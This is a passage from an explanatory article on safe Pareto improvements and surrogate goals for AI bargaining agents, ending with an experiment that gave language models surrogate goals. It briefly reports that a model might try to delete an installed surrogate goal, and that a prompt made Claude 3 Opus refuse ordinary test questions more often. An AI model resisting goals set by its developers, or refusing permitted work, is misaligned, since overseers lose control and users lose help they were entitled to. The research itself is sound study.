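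Now each AI puts its default program inside a renegotiation program, with a rule that replaces any use of a doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program and computes that the defaults would set off the device. Both rules replace that outcome with the same struggle, so the programs carry it out. A still demands 50%, B still demands 80%, and they still fight, but by less destructive means.

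If A alone had offered to renegotiate, B's program would have triggered the device as before. It would also have triggered the device if B's rule had replaced doomsday with "B gets 80%", because the two results would not have matched.

### Why a player would submit one

For any default program, A can compare submitting it alone with submitting it inside a renegotiation program. The effect depends on what B has submitted:

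| B's program | Effect on A of offering to renegotiate |
|---|---|
| Does not renegotiate | None |
| Renegotiates, but to a different outcome | None |
| Renegotiates to the same outcome | A does at least as well |

The first two rows depend on the no-punishment assumption that, if A's offer fails, B's program acts as if A had submitted only its default program.

A then never loses by offering to renegotiate, whatever it believes about B. It expects to gain if it thinks B might propose the same improvement on a clash. The paper also assumes that a player who expects no difference will choose to renegotiate.

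This proof works for any replacement rule, so A and B each have a reason to propose some improvement, but the proof doesn't show that they have a reason to propose the same one.

### Bargaining over the replacement

Many games offer several SPIs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the research by Macé and colleagues, gives the example of two countries that could replace a war with a lottery for the territory. If Aliceland would win the war 60% of the time, it may accept only a lottery with those odds, while Bobbesia may accept only an even one. Both prefer either lottery to war, but they go to war if they cannot agree on the odds.

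Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested that a player could accept whatever SPI the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. This avoids the clash but lets the others pick the SPI they like best. DiGiovanni and colleagues wanted a method that required less deference.

In the second algorithm, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for everyone. Otherwise, the default programs clash.

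The players have to agree on the selection rule in advance. The paper argues that this doesn't give them another thing to fight over, because a player who dislikes the rule can change its set of acceptable outcomes to get the same result that another rule would have given.

A wider set makes an overlap more likely, but it may also leave the player who widened it worse off. The question is how much a player can add to the set without taking that risk.

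### The Pareto meet minimum

An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. The Pareto meet minimum is the combination of each player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues take the term from the economist Matthew Rabin.

The table shows it for the oil dispute, the concert game described earlier, and the Costly War game that Macé and colleagues use. In Costly War, two countries can divide a territory worth 100 in any proportion, and a war leaves each with −50.

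| Game | Efficient outcomes | First player's lowest payoff | Second player's lowest payoff | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil dispute | (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Concert game | Bach (4, 1) and Stravinsky (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Costly War | Every division of the 100 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Lotteries between the listed outcomes don't change these minimums. In the concert game, neither concert gives payoffs of 2 and 1, but the players could get them on average by rolling a die. They would hear Bach together on a 1 or 2, hear Stravinsky together on a 3 or 4, and go to separate concerts on a 5 or 6. They would deliberately waste a third of their evenings, but both would do better than if they never met. In the Scheduling Game, the minimum is 1 each, which slot 3 gives.

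A fallback at this point is attractive because it improves on a disaster without rewarding the other side for causing one. In Costly War, a fallback worth 0 to each country is 50 better than war for both, but gives Bobbesia no more than surrendering the whole territory would.

To make sure that the sets overlap, each country adds a particular group of outcomes to its set. If the alternative is war, Aliceland and Bobbesia each add every outcome that gives the other country exactly 0 and themselves at least 0. Both groups contain the outcome where each country gets 0, so the sets overlap whatever else they contain.

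But Aliceland should not accept 0 each from every opponent. The two sets might already overlap at a limited war that would leave Aliceland with 30 and Bobbesia with −10. If both countries also accepted 0 each, the selection rule might choose that instead, and Aliceland would get 0 instead of 30. Its program therefore has to take into account what Aliceland would otherwise get from this opponent. In this case, the program adds only outcomes that give Bobbesia exactly 0 and Aliceland at least 30.

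DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a player never does worse by adding outcomes in this way, and that if all players do so, each gets at least their part of the Pareto meet minimum. The proof requires that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone as the current choice never leads the selection rule to choose something worse for anyone. The result also covers games with more than two players.

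The players can get this protection even if they have badly mistaken beliefs about each other. According to Macé and colleagues, a compromise that Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 also guarantees the minimum if every player uses it, but he did not prove that each player would prefer to use it.

How much the guarantee helps depends on how bad conflict is compared with surrender. If two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than suffer annihilation, the guarantee rules out annihilation. But in Fearon's version of the desert dispute, Aliceland expects half the desert's value from a war and nothing from surrendering, and Bobbesia also prefers war to surrender. The guaranteed minimum is below what either country expects from fighting, so the guarantee does not prevent that war.

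### Why the guarantee goes no higher

In Costly War, the fallback still wastes the whole value of the territory. Aliceland could avoid more waste by also accepting an even split after a clash. But Bobbesia could then get 50 by leaving Aliceland's favourite outcomes out of its own set. If Bobbesia would otherwise have accepted one of those outcomes, Aliceland ends up worse off for accepting the even split. The argument that nobody would respond badly to Aliceland's additions therefore no longer works.

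Aliceland may also expect to do very well without being generous. Macé and colleagues imagine that Aliceland is almost certain Bobbesia will propose Aliceland's best outcome as the fallback. Aliceland's best reply is then to insist on that outcome too. If Bobbesia expects the same of Aliceland, both are disappointed, and only the minimum prevents war.

More rounds of renegotiation need not help, even if every round has to make both countries better off. In an appendix, DiGiovanni and colleagues construct beliefs that leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum. For example, in a ten-round version of Costly War, each country might expect the other's offers to rise steadily to 99. It then has to raise its own offer by only a tenth of a point each round, reaching 1 in the last. If both countries reason this way, both gain a little in every round and finish with 1 each out of a possible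 100.

### How much the assumptions carry

The proofs assume that the players commit independently. A player who commits first may influence what the others do and can no longer adjust to their choices. Independence can also fail when two agents reason alike, because each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Macé and colleagues therefore require that the players either see little such evidence or ignore it.

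DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without simultaneous commitments, but wants to check this more carefully. If agents are harder to persuade to join after someone has already committed, an AI developer that waits too long to commit to an SPI may lose the chance.

The programs also have to read each other exactly. A renegotiation program must first recognise that its opponent follows the same template, then work out what the opponent's default program would have done, even though that program may never run. If A cannot make both checks, B might bargain more aggressively because A has offered a fallback. These checks would be especially hard with language models.

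The assumptions about beliefs are the most contested. They require each player to be certain that no other player will punish its offer, not even players who do not use SPIs. The summary by Macé and colleagues originally called these assumptions mild, but since a revision in July 2026 it has called them arguably strong.

In practice, a player does not need certainty. Suppose, using invented figures for Costly War, that Aliceland sees a 10% chance of a clash that its offer would turn from −50 into 0. The offer is worth 5 on average. But a Bobbesia that has stayed out might take the offer as a sign of weakness and demand everything, when it would otherwise have agreed to an even split. If Aliceland would yield to that demand, it would lose 50, so the offer is worthwhile if the chance of this is below 10%. If Aliceland would fight, it would lose 100, so the chance must be below 5%.

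DiGiovanni argues that we should expect no punishment because A can withhold the fallback from anyone who bargains harder against SPI users. B then gains nothing by bargaining harder to exploit the fallback. This works only if B reads the terms of A's offer.

### A flaw in the second algorithm

The gap Lukas Finnveden found is in the version in which players name sets of outcomes. When Aliceland adds its fallback outcomes, a narrow set becomes less risky for Bobbesia, and the paper's argument did not account for this. The argument was that Bobbesia has no reason to narrow its own set, because none of the added outcomes is both better for Bobbesia and worse for Aliceland than what they would have got anyway.

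Suppose Aliceland would accept an even split of 50 each after a clash and might accept as little as 20. Bobbesia can take the even split or hold out for at least 80. Without a fallback, holding out risks a war worth −50, so Bobbesia should do it only if it is more than 77% sure of success. With a guaranteed fallback of 0, it needs to be only 63% sure. If the fallback leads Bobbesia to hold out, Aliceland is worse off, because it gets 20 or 0 instead of 50.

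Under the proposed repair, Aliceland would make the fallback conditional, so Bobbesia would face war again if it narrowed its set. DiGiovanni thinks this probably fixes the problem but has not yet confirmed it formally. The repair also makes exact reading more important, because Aliceland has to know how Bobbesia would have responded to a program that Aliceland did not submit.

### Better than the default, but best?

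Oesterheld identified another problem in an essay on a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates it in the agenda. An SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original sense is better for everyone than letting the delegates play the original game. But the principals could also tell their delegates to play a third game, which might be better still for one principal.

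The borrower in the Complicated Temptation Game had such an option, which was to insist on its favourite project. Bob has one too, since he could have his agent refuse every threat. Even if a surrogate goal is better for Bob than his agent's original policy, it may not be better than refusal.

One solution Oesterheld proposes is decision factorization, which means breaking a large decision into parts and deciding them in order. Bob first decides only whether to give his agent a surrogate goal, so he compares having the goal with not having it, which is the comparison the theory covers. The agent then makes the remaining decisions, including any other commitments, with the goal in place.

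However, Bob may not want to split the decision. If he already sees that a policy of refusal would serve him best overall, he has a reason to adopt it at once and skip the first stage. Factorization works better for principals who don't yet know which other commitments they will want.

Renegotiation programs can close the gap in a different way, because their default program can be anything. If A finds a third option that it prefers to both its old program and the SPI built on that program, A can put that option inside a renegotiation program. Under the no-punishment assumption, A will then do at least as well as if it had used the option alone. A therefore doesn't need to treat any particular way of bargaining as the default.

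Neither solution is secure yet. The argument for renegotiation depends on assumptions that DiGiovanni's agenda still lists for further study. Factorization works only if the surrogate goal comes before other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni would prioritize the timing of surrogate goals if the assumptions about beliefs and exact reading turn out to be dubious and surrogate goals don't need them.

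### Refusing in order to look tough

A party might also turn down an SPI because of what joining would reveal. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, so joining reveals nothing in their model. They leave open what happens when one party moves first and its choice could reveal private information.

A small invented example shows how this might work. Bobbesia knows whether a war would cost it 10 or 40, but Aliceland does not. The chance of war is 50% in either case, and an SPI would remove the cost. Refusing it therefore costs Bobbesia an average of 5 if it is tough and 20 if it is vulnerable. But Aliceland may take a refusal as a sign of toughness and make a better offer:

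| Average gain to Bobbesia from looking tough | If war would cost it 10 | If war would cost it 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | Joins | Joins |
| Between 5 and 20 | Refuses | Joins |
| More than 20 | Refuses | Refuses |

If the gain is between 5 and 20, only a tough Bobbesia refuses, so Aliceland is right to infer toughness from a refusal. If the gain is larger, a vulnerable Bobbesia refuses too, and Aliceland can no longer learn anything from a refusal. Bobbesia may still be afraid to join, because joining could make it look weak. The SPI then goes unused, even though it would spare Bobbesia the damage of any war.

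A refusal can also be misleading. A tough country may be more likely to end up fighting, which gives it more use for an SPI. If the chance of war is 80% for a tough Bobbesia and 10% for a vulnerable one, the tough one loses 8 on average by refusing and the vulnerable one loses only 4. Refusing is then easier for the country that would suffer more in a war.

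## Which conflicts can be made less costly

Even if all the parties want an SPI, their dispute may not allow one. In the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer could replace a war with a harmless clash because each country had two unarmed actions that it would normally never use. Bob's surrogate goal also relies on an action that Alice would normally never take, burning her own money.

If neither country can disarm, the game is ordinary Chicken, and changing the delegates' goals no longer helps. The parliaments can relabel the two remaining actions, but this only rearranges the same four outcomes. If a clash now leads to peace, another pair of actions that used to lead to peace now leads to war. The parliaments also can't agree on one outcome in advance if each hopes to win the desert.

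### Playing for tokens

In a token game, the parties choose symbolic actions, for instance by writing them on slips of paper and revealing them together. The slips matter only because the parties have committed to act on the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* illustrates this with two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, which includes some of the other's territory, and can either send its navy or just make an announcement. Claiming the full seaway is strictly dominated because it causes international outrage if the other country claims less, so by default both claim only the disputed part.

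The token game makes use of the full claims. If one country claims the full seaway with its navy and the other does so by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. The total of 7 is more than any default outcome offers. The countries write "navy" or "announcement" and then do the following:

| What they write | Default payoffs | What they do instead | New average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
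| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | Go to war half the time, and otherwise share the disputed part | −4, −4 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | Hold a lottery for the full seaway, which the first wins two times in three | 5, 2 |
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | Share the disputed part one time in five, and otherwise hold an even lottery for the full seaway | 3.2, 3.2 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the countries face the same strategic choice as before. (The paper prints −5.5 for the first row, but its formula gives −4.) If both countries write "navy", war still follows half the time, because a clash has to remain bad enough to discourage both from writing it.

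The new payoffs are averages, which weakens the guarantee. A country that would have won the disputed part outright, for a payoff of 5, now has a one in three chance of ending up with −1. Token games without lotteries avoid this risk but allow fewer improvements.

### Promises that others can check

Outsiders can see whether the countries do what the slips require, which matters if a court has to enforce the agreement or the parties rely on their reputations. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* compares token games with two other kinds of promise that observers can check afterwards.

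One is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. The other is default-remapping, in which a party reveals what it would have done and promises to do something else instead. This requires a credible record of the default. For example, a player might have publicly planned to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. The kind of promise affects how hard it is to find an SPI:

| Promise | How hard it is to find out whether an SPI exists |
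|---|---|
| Disarmament | NP-complete, even with two players of whom only one disarms |
| Token game with lotteries | Fast |
| Token game without lotteries | Fast for any fixed number of players, and slower as that number grows |
| Default-remapping by one party | At least as hard as an NP-complete problem |
| Default-remapping by all parties | Fast |

Even checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as checking whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. No one knows a method that always solves that problem quickly, although most computer scientists think it is easier than NP-complete problems.

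Default-remapping by all parties is the most powerful of these promises. It gives an SPI whenever the outcomes that remain after removing dominated actions include one that could be improved for someone without making anyone worse off. The parties replace that outcome and keep the others. This works because the record already fixes what each party would have done, so making a clash harmless can't tempt anyone to clash more often. But few parties could produce such a record, and parties might plan more aggressively if they knew how it would be used.

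### Adding money

The same two researchers later studied what money could add to token games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, begin with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede:

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves | Second player concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
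| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding is strictly dominated by swerving, so the second player would normally never do it. But it gives the players a total of 8, compared with 6 for the other peaceful outcomes. If they can pay each other, they can share the difference:

| Tokens | Default payoffs | What the players do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | Crash five times in twelve, and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
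| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Each default payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This is at least as good as *v* for any payoff up to 5, the most either player can get when nobody concedes. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where each player dares one time in six, each player's average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83.

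Payments can even help when there are no spare actions. Suppose conceding is impossible, but the first player gets 6 instead of 5 for daring when the other swerves. The payoffs in that outcome total 7, more than in any other. The players can then raise the first player's other payoffs from −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6 while leaving the second player's unchanged, so only the first player benefits.

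A commitment to burn money can also make an SPI possible. Sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff also raises the other's. This would change the other player's incentives, and the players might then choose differently. The other player can prevent this by committing to burn the extra payoff. If this makes an SPI possible in a two-player game that otherwise had none, only one player can gain from the SPI.

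The countries could also burn money instead of fighting the remaining war over the seaway. They could share the disputed part, which gives them 2 each, and then each burn 6. They would be no better off than under the lottery, but nobody would die.

### Selling a bet on the outcome

The players would rather give the money away than burn it, but giving it to something they cared about would make a clash less bad for them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the right to the money in advance to someone outside the game, at a price that doesn't depend on what the players then do.

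This works in plain Chicken, with the payoffs above but no option to concede. Both players promise to swerve regardless of their tokens, so each gets 3. They then make the payments needed to reproduce the payoffs for the tokens they chose. If only the first player's token is "dare", for instance, the second pays the first 2, which leaves them with 5 and 1. If both tokens are "dare", each player pays 12 to whoever bought the right to the money. Both players end up with −9, as if they had crashed, and the buyer receives 24.

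A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium thinks this will happen with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, so the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If the players sell it for that price and split the proceeds, each gets 1/3 more whatever happens. Their average combined payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in this game, and they never crash.

The buyer is just making a bet. Even a cautious buyer should pay something for the right, since it never costs its owner anything after the purchase. Two separate pairs of players could also swap these rights instead of selling them.

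The scheme depends on three conditions. The players must not commit to daring before the sale, because that would raise the price. The buyer must have no influence over the players, since it profits when both dare. The players must not learn anything about each other from the price, which a third party could keep secret until the game ends. A buyer would also worry that the players had secretly agreed not to dare.

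Paying is another difficulty. In the model, players can transfer any amount without loss, but two countries that had both written "war" would each have to hand over a sum as painful as the war would have been. They might not have the money, or might refuse to pay.

### When each method works

In a token game, an outcome that is already efficient can't get better for one player without getting worse for another, so its payoffs have to stay the same. The other payoffs must keep their relative spacing, so if two different payoffs of the same player stay fixed, all of that player's payoffs do. This is why games with several efficient outcomes are difficult. The conditions below concern outcomes that survive the removal of dominated actions, and leave aside cases where a single agreement would be better than all of them:

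| Method | When an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| Changing the delegates' goals | The game contains a matching set of actions whose outcomes are never worse for anyone and sometimes better |
| Token game, two players | No surviving outcome is efficient, or one is and some further conditions hold |
| Token game with money burning, two players | No surviving outcome is efficient, or there is one efficient pair of payoffs and it includes the best surviving payoff of a player whose payoffs vary |
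| Token game with payments | No surviving outcome has the highest possible total, or some player whose payoffs vary always gets the same payoff in those that do, and it is that player's best or worst |
| Token game with an outside buyer | At least one surviving outcome falls short of the highest possible total |

Plain Chicken passes only the last test. Its three peaceful outcomes are all efficient and share the highest total payoff, 6. The condition for an outside buyer also assumes that the buyer thinks every surviving outcome is possible.

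### A test on random games

To see how often the methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games for each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each method, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one would add to the players' total payoff if every surviving outcome were equally likely. Games without an SPI count as zero in the average gains below.

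| Method | Games with an SPI | Average joint gain | Share of best gain a player gets from the other's favourite SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 | 14% |
| One fixed agreement, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 10% |
| Changing delegates' goals | 6.4% | 0.042 | 46% |
| Changing goals, with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 75% |
| Changing goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 7% |
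| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 15% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 14% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 9% |

Token games with payments do far better than the alternatives, but 71% of their SPIs benefit only one player. The other player has no reason to object, but also no incentive to make an effort. A fixed fee for joining may not be safe. In the example with a payoff of 6, the first player gains nothing when that outcome occurs, so paying a fee would leave that player worse off.

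The last column measures the SPI selection problem in games where both players can gain but prefer different SPIs. In token games with payments, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets 9% of the gain that their own favourite would have given them. When the SPIs only change delegates' goals, the player gets 46%, and such disagreements arise in only 0.2% of all games. If the players use Nash's bargaining solution instead, they get an average of 62% of their best gain in token games with payments and 82% when only delegates' goals change.

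The results also depend on which actions players are assumed to avoid. In the main test, a player avoids an action only if a single other action is always better. Under a stronger assumption, players also avoid actions that are always worse than some random mix of others. This rules out more actions and so leaves more spare ones. The share of games with an SPI then rises by 11.3% to 53.4% in relative terms, according to the paper's text, though the largest increase in its data is 54.1%. With money burning, for example, the share rises from 10.6% to 16.4%.

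The test compares methods fairly on the same games, and drawing payoffs from a bell curve gave similar results. But it is weak evidence of how many wars or lawsuits an SPI could help with. Most disputes are hard because one side's gain is the other's loss except when they fight, and independently drawn payoffs leave out this pattern. They also almost never give two outcomes the same total. When parties divide a fixed prize, many divisions have the same total, and payments then fail for the same reason as in plain Chicken. The 46.3% is therefore probably too high for disputes of that kind.

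However, a random game includes only the actions the computer generated, whereas people can invent new ones, such as sending a leader without an army. The average gains also rest on the assumption that a clash is at least as likely as any other surviving outcome, which may be far from true in a particular dispute.

### When there is nothing to save

A conflict is constant-sum if the parties' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. Anything that helps one then hurts the other, so no SPI exists unless the parties normally ignore some option with a higher total. Few real fights are constant-sum, because fighting usually destroys something. But a country may value its rival's losses because they make it safer. If Aliceland and Bobbesia each gain as much from the other's losses as the other suffers, there may be no way to make a war between them better for both, even if both call it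 ruinous.

A party may also want to cause the harm anyway, which is not a threat as Oesterheld and colleagues use the word. Suppose Alice's $100 of advertisements would bring her $150 in sales. She would run them regardless of what Bob did, and burning $100 would be no substitute. Bob could still pay her not to run them, since they would cost him $200 and earn her only $50. But if she would pay $300 just to see his business fail, he would no longer gain by paying her enough to stop.

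### Hidden information

The parties can build a token game only if they know enough about each other's payoffs to tell whether an outcome is an improvement. Suppose a clash is usually disastrous for both countries, but one time in ten Bobbesia is so well armed that a clash is worth 2 to it. Only Bobbesia knows when this is so. A mediator could offer to replace any clash with a coin toss for a prize worth 3, giving each country 1.5 on average. A well-armed Bobbesia would refuse. It would accept a two-in-three chance of winning, but then Aliceland would get 1 on average instead of 1.5, even in the nine cases out of ten when Bobbesia is not so well armed.

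The countries could instead tell the mediator their payoffs in confidence, and the mediator could choose a replacement that suits both. But Bobbesia would have a reason to claim to be well armed if that got it better odds.

Fighting can reveal hidden strength. Suppose Aliceland thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war, Bobbesia thinks its own chance is 70%, and each would suffer war losses worth a tenth of the prize. Aliceland will accept a lottery for the prize only if its chance of winning is at least 70%, and Bobbesia wants at least 60%, so no lottery satisfies both. A mock war would satisfy both if each side won it exactly when it would have won the real one. They could still disagree about the odds, but they would need a harmless contest that depended on the same troops, weapons and willingness to suffer.

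### Single combat and counting coup

Single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, is an old attempt at such a contest. It saves lives, but it can change who wins. In the earlier example of the bargaining range, both countries would prefer a duel to war only if Aliceland's champion had between a 50% and a 70% chance of winning. With a stronger army, Aliceland would refuse a duel with even odds. A duel with odds both countries would accept would still not be an SPI, because Aliceland might lose it when its army would have won.

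The losing side also has to accept the result. In Herodotus's account, Sparta and Argos agreed to settle a territorial dispute by a fight between 300 champions from each side. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives claimed victory because they had more survivors, and the Spartans claimed it because their man had stayed on the field. The two armies then fought, with heavy losses.

Counting coup is closer to a surrogate goal. Among many peoples of the North American Great Plains, a warrior could win great honour by touching an armed enemy and getting away, often more than by killing one. A harmless touch replaced a death, but it still took courage and skill, so it revealed some of the same qualities that a fight would.

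Whole communities recognised the honour that the practice earned, an advantage that Bob lacks. The practice also worked best when warriors wanted honour. A touch does not move a rival off a hunting ground, and warriors on the Plains also fought and killed for land and horses. For the same reason, Aliceland could not win an oil field by touching a Bobbesian general.

### People outside the bargain

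A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) guarantees only that the parties to it will be no worse off. If two airlines are heading for a price war, they could instruct their pricing agents to hold a mock one and raise fares again straight afterwards. Both airlines would gain at their passengers' expense. Competition law in many countries would forbid such a deal for that reason.

Outsiders can also benefit. A country that would have taken in refugees gains if Aliceland and Bobbesia stop fighting, and might help pay for the arrangement. But in Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, the payoffs leave out the few people who live in the desert. For them, an agreement that spares both armies might only make annexation easier.

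## Whether AI agents can be given surrogate goals

Bob needs an agent that responds to burnt money exactly as it responds to hostile advertising. He could write that rule into an agent made of explicit code, but with a language model he has to produce the behaviour indirectly and then check that it worked. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, in what they believed was the first experiment on surrogate goals or SPIs.

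### Four methods

The simplest method is to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and instruct the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. The prompt also includes short examples of what counts as a surrogate threat, such as a threat to set fire to one's own savings, and what doesn't, such as a letter full of cash that happens to be on fire or a threat to hire a hacker.

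Prompts like this often include examples of good answers, but here the right answer depends on how the model responds to ordinary threats. If it would give in to such a threat one time in four, it should give in to the matching surrogate threat equally often, which is hard to convey with a few examples. The model may also give in to the surrogate threat less often because it can infer that burning the money would not hurt its user.

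The second method hides this fact from the model when it decides. It uses a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model several times, each time in a fresh context with no memory of the other calls. One test scenario involves David, who owns a restaurant, and ScamCo, a fraudulent company that wants him to pay for a listing in its online directory. David believes that spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant would cost ScamCo about $5,000 (an invented figure, since the amounts vary). ScamCo phones and says that it will burn $5,000 of its own money unless he buys the listing. The scaffold then takes three steps:

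1. Detection: the model checks whether the text contains a coercive threat, whether the threat is to burn banknotes, and whether the banknotes belong to the threatener. Here the answer to all three is yes.
2. Translation: in a new context, the model rewrites the story with as few changes as possible. ScamCo now threatens to spend $5,000 on spreading rumours.
3. Response: in a third context that doesn't mention surrogate goals, the model reads the rewritten story and decides whether David should buy the listing. The agent gives that answer to ScamCo.

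If the model detects no surrogate threat, the scaffold passes on the original text untranslated. When detection and translation work perfectly, the agent must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, because the model making the decision sees only ordinary threats. Running all three steps in one long chain of reasoning would lose this guarantee.

This agent has a concession-equivalent policy at a ratio of 1, but it has no surrogate goal in the literal sense, because no part of it is averse to burnt money. This may be an advantage, because a model might try to delete a surrogate goal. Alice could also read the scaffold's code, but she would have to trust that Bob was running it, and the model inside would still be opaque. Bob could add a premium by having the translation step turn $100 of burnt money into $110 of advertising.

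The third method uses the same scaffold with a model specially trained to translate. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. They used 71 pairs of surrogate and ordinary threats and kept 30 for testing.

The fourth method drops the scaffold and fine-tunes the model to respond correctly. Ideally, one would measure how likely the model is to give in to an ordinary threat, then adjust the model until it is equally likely to give in to the surrogate threat. But the developers of many models don't reveal these probabilities. Even with full access, computing them would be infeasible for a model that reasons before it answers, because it can reach the same decision through too many lines of reasoning to count.

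Instead, the researchers collected GPT-3.5's written responses to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it to keep its old responses to ordinary threats and to ignore pointless threats. The training responses never mentioned surrogate goals. This could have confused the model, but the method worked surprisingly well.

They also tried training GPT-3.5 on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model. The two models gave in to threats at different rates, so they adjusted GPT-4's responses to match GPT-3.5's rate. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in two times in ten and GPT-4 five times in ten, they discarded some of GPT-4's concessions until only two in ten of its remaining responses were concessions. GPT-3.5 still did better when trained on its own responses.

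### Measuring whether the responses match

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios on topics from online fraud to military coups, and people corrected them in two rounds of review. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model can only give in or refuse.

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues take no position on whether that is a reasonable policy, but it makes the test trivial to pass. A model that refuses every threat responds the same way whether the threat involves burnt money or rumours, so it gets a perfect score without having a surrogate goal.

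Other models had the opposite problem. They often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so they too would have seemed to have a surrogate goal already. The researchers suggest that the models learned this from their training text, in which people rarely threaten to do things the other person wouldn't mind. Someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread probably has some reason to think the other person would hate that.

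The researchers wanted more varied behaviour, so they told every model to ignore silly threats and give in to highly effective ones, and gave examples of each. The default behaviour that the four methods had to reproduce therefore came partly from these instructions.

They then ran each scenario 20 times and recorded how often the model gave in. Let *p*<sub>d</sub> be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *p*<sub>s</sub> the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of (*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>d</sub>)² across scenarios, so zero is a perfect match.

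With only 20 runs, chance alone produces differences. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to each of the two threats, two sets of 20 runs will have an average squared difference of 0.025, which looks like a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers correct for this by estimating how much of the squared difference is due to chance and subtracting it. The corrected figure is negative when the two sets of runs are closer than chance would lead one to expect. Its square root gives the rough size of the gap, so a true value of 0.001 corresponds to about 3 percentage points.

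### What the methods achieved

The percentages in this table are rough conversions of the same kind:

| | Prompt | Three-step scaffold | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats treated like ordinary ones | Much the worst | Close second | Best |
| Responses to ordinary threats | Changed | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Pointless threats | Inconsistent across models | Good | Generally good |
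| Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat | Over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without | At most 1–5%, depending on the model | About 9% |
| Scores on standard tests | Much worse for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The clearest result is that the prompt did worst, which held across the models tested. The order of fine-tuning and the scaffold is less certain, because no model allowed a clean comparison between them. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and tested it on the 32 scenarios they had not used for training. With the scaffold, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that they got answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Safety training may explain the refusals, because the translation step requires the model to write a threat of real harm.

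Even a gap of 3 percentage points could matter to Alice. With the earlier figures, she makes $27 per threat if Bob's agent gives in 70% of the time. If it gave in to only 67% of surrogate threats, she would make $23.70 per threat and go back to advertisements. A 10% premium would offset a shortfall of only about 1.3 points, and offsetting 3 points would take a 25% premium. If the agent instead gave in to 73% of surrogate threats, Alice would switch to them, and the extra concessions would cost Bob only $1.80 per threat. Bob should therefore prefer an agent that gives in slightly too often over one that gives in slightly too rarely. The squared difference treats both errors alike, so a good score doesn't show which one an agent makes.

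### Side effects

A model with the goal of preventing money from being burned might act on it even when nobody is making a threat. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4 to create 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn for reasons other than a threat. In 950 of them the burning would be accidental, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money, usually as performance art. Some were meant to be tricky, for example by describing a bush fire as "threatening" a house with money in it.

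The scaffold changed behaviour least because it affects only cases that the model classifies as surrogate threats. Fine-tuning changed behaviour by about 9%. The prompt changed it by more than 10% when the model had to answer without reasoning first, a change that Oesterheld and colleagues think would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

The prompt also affected unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4, which was about as capable, did not get worse on these tests, but the prompt made it refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. Only the prompt lowered scores on a test of truthfulness, and it did so for only a few models.

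The test of goals and personality is weaker evidence than it might seem. The researchers sampled 2,200 statements on 22 themes but compared answers to only 197, because they excluded any statement that at least one combination of model and method had failed to answer. They had no usable answers on the desire to acquire wealth, which seems especially relevant to an agent that is supposed to dislike burning money.

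### From equal responses to redirected threats

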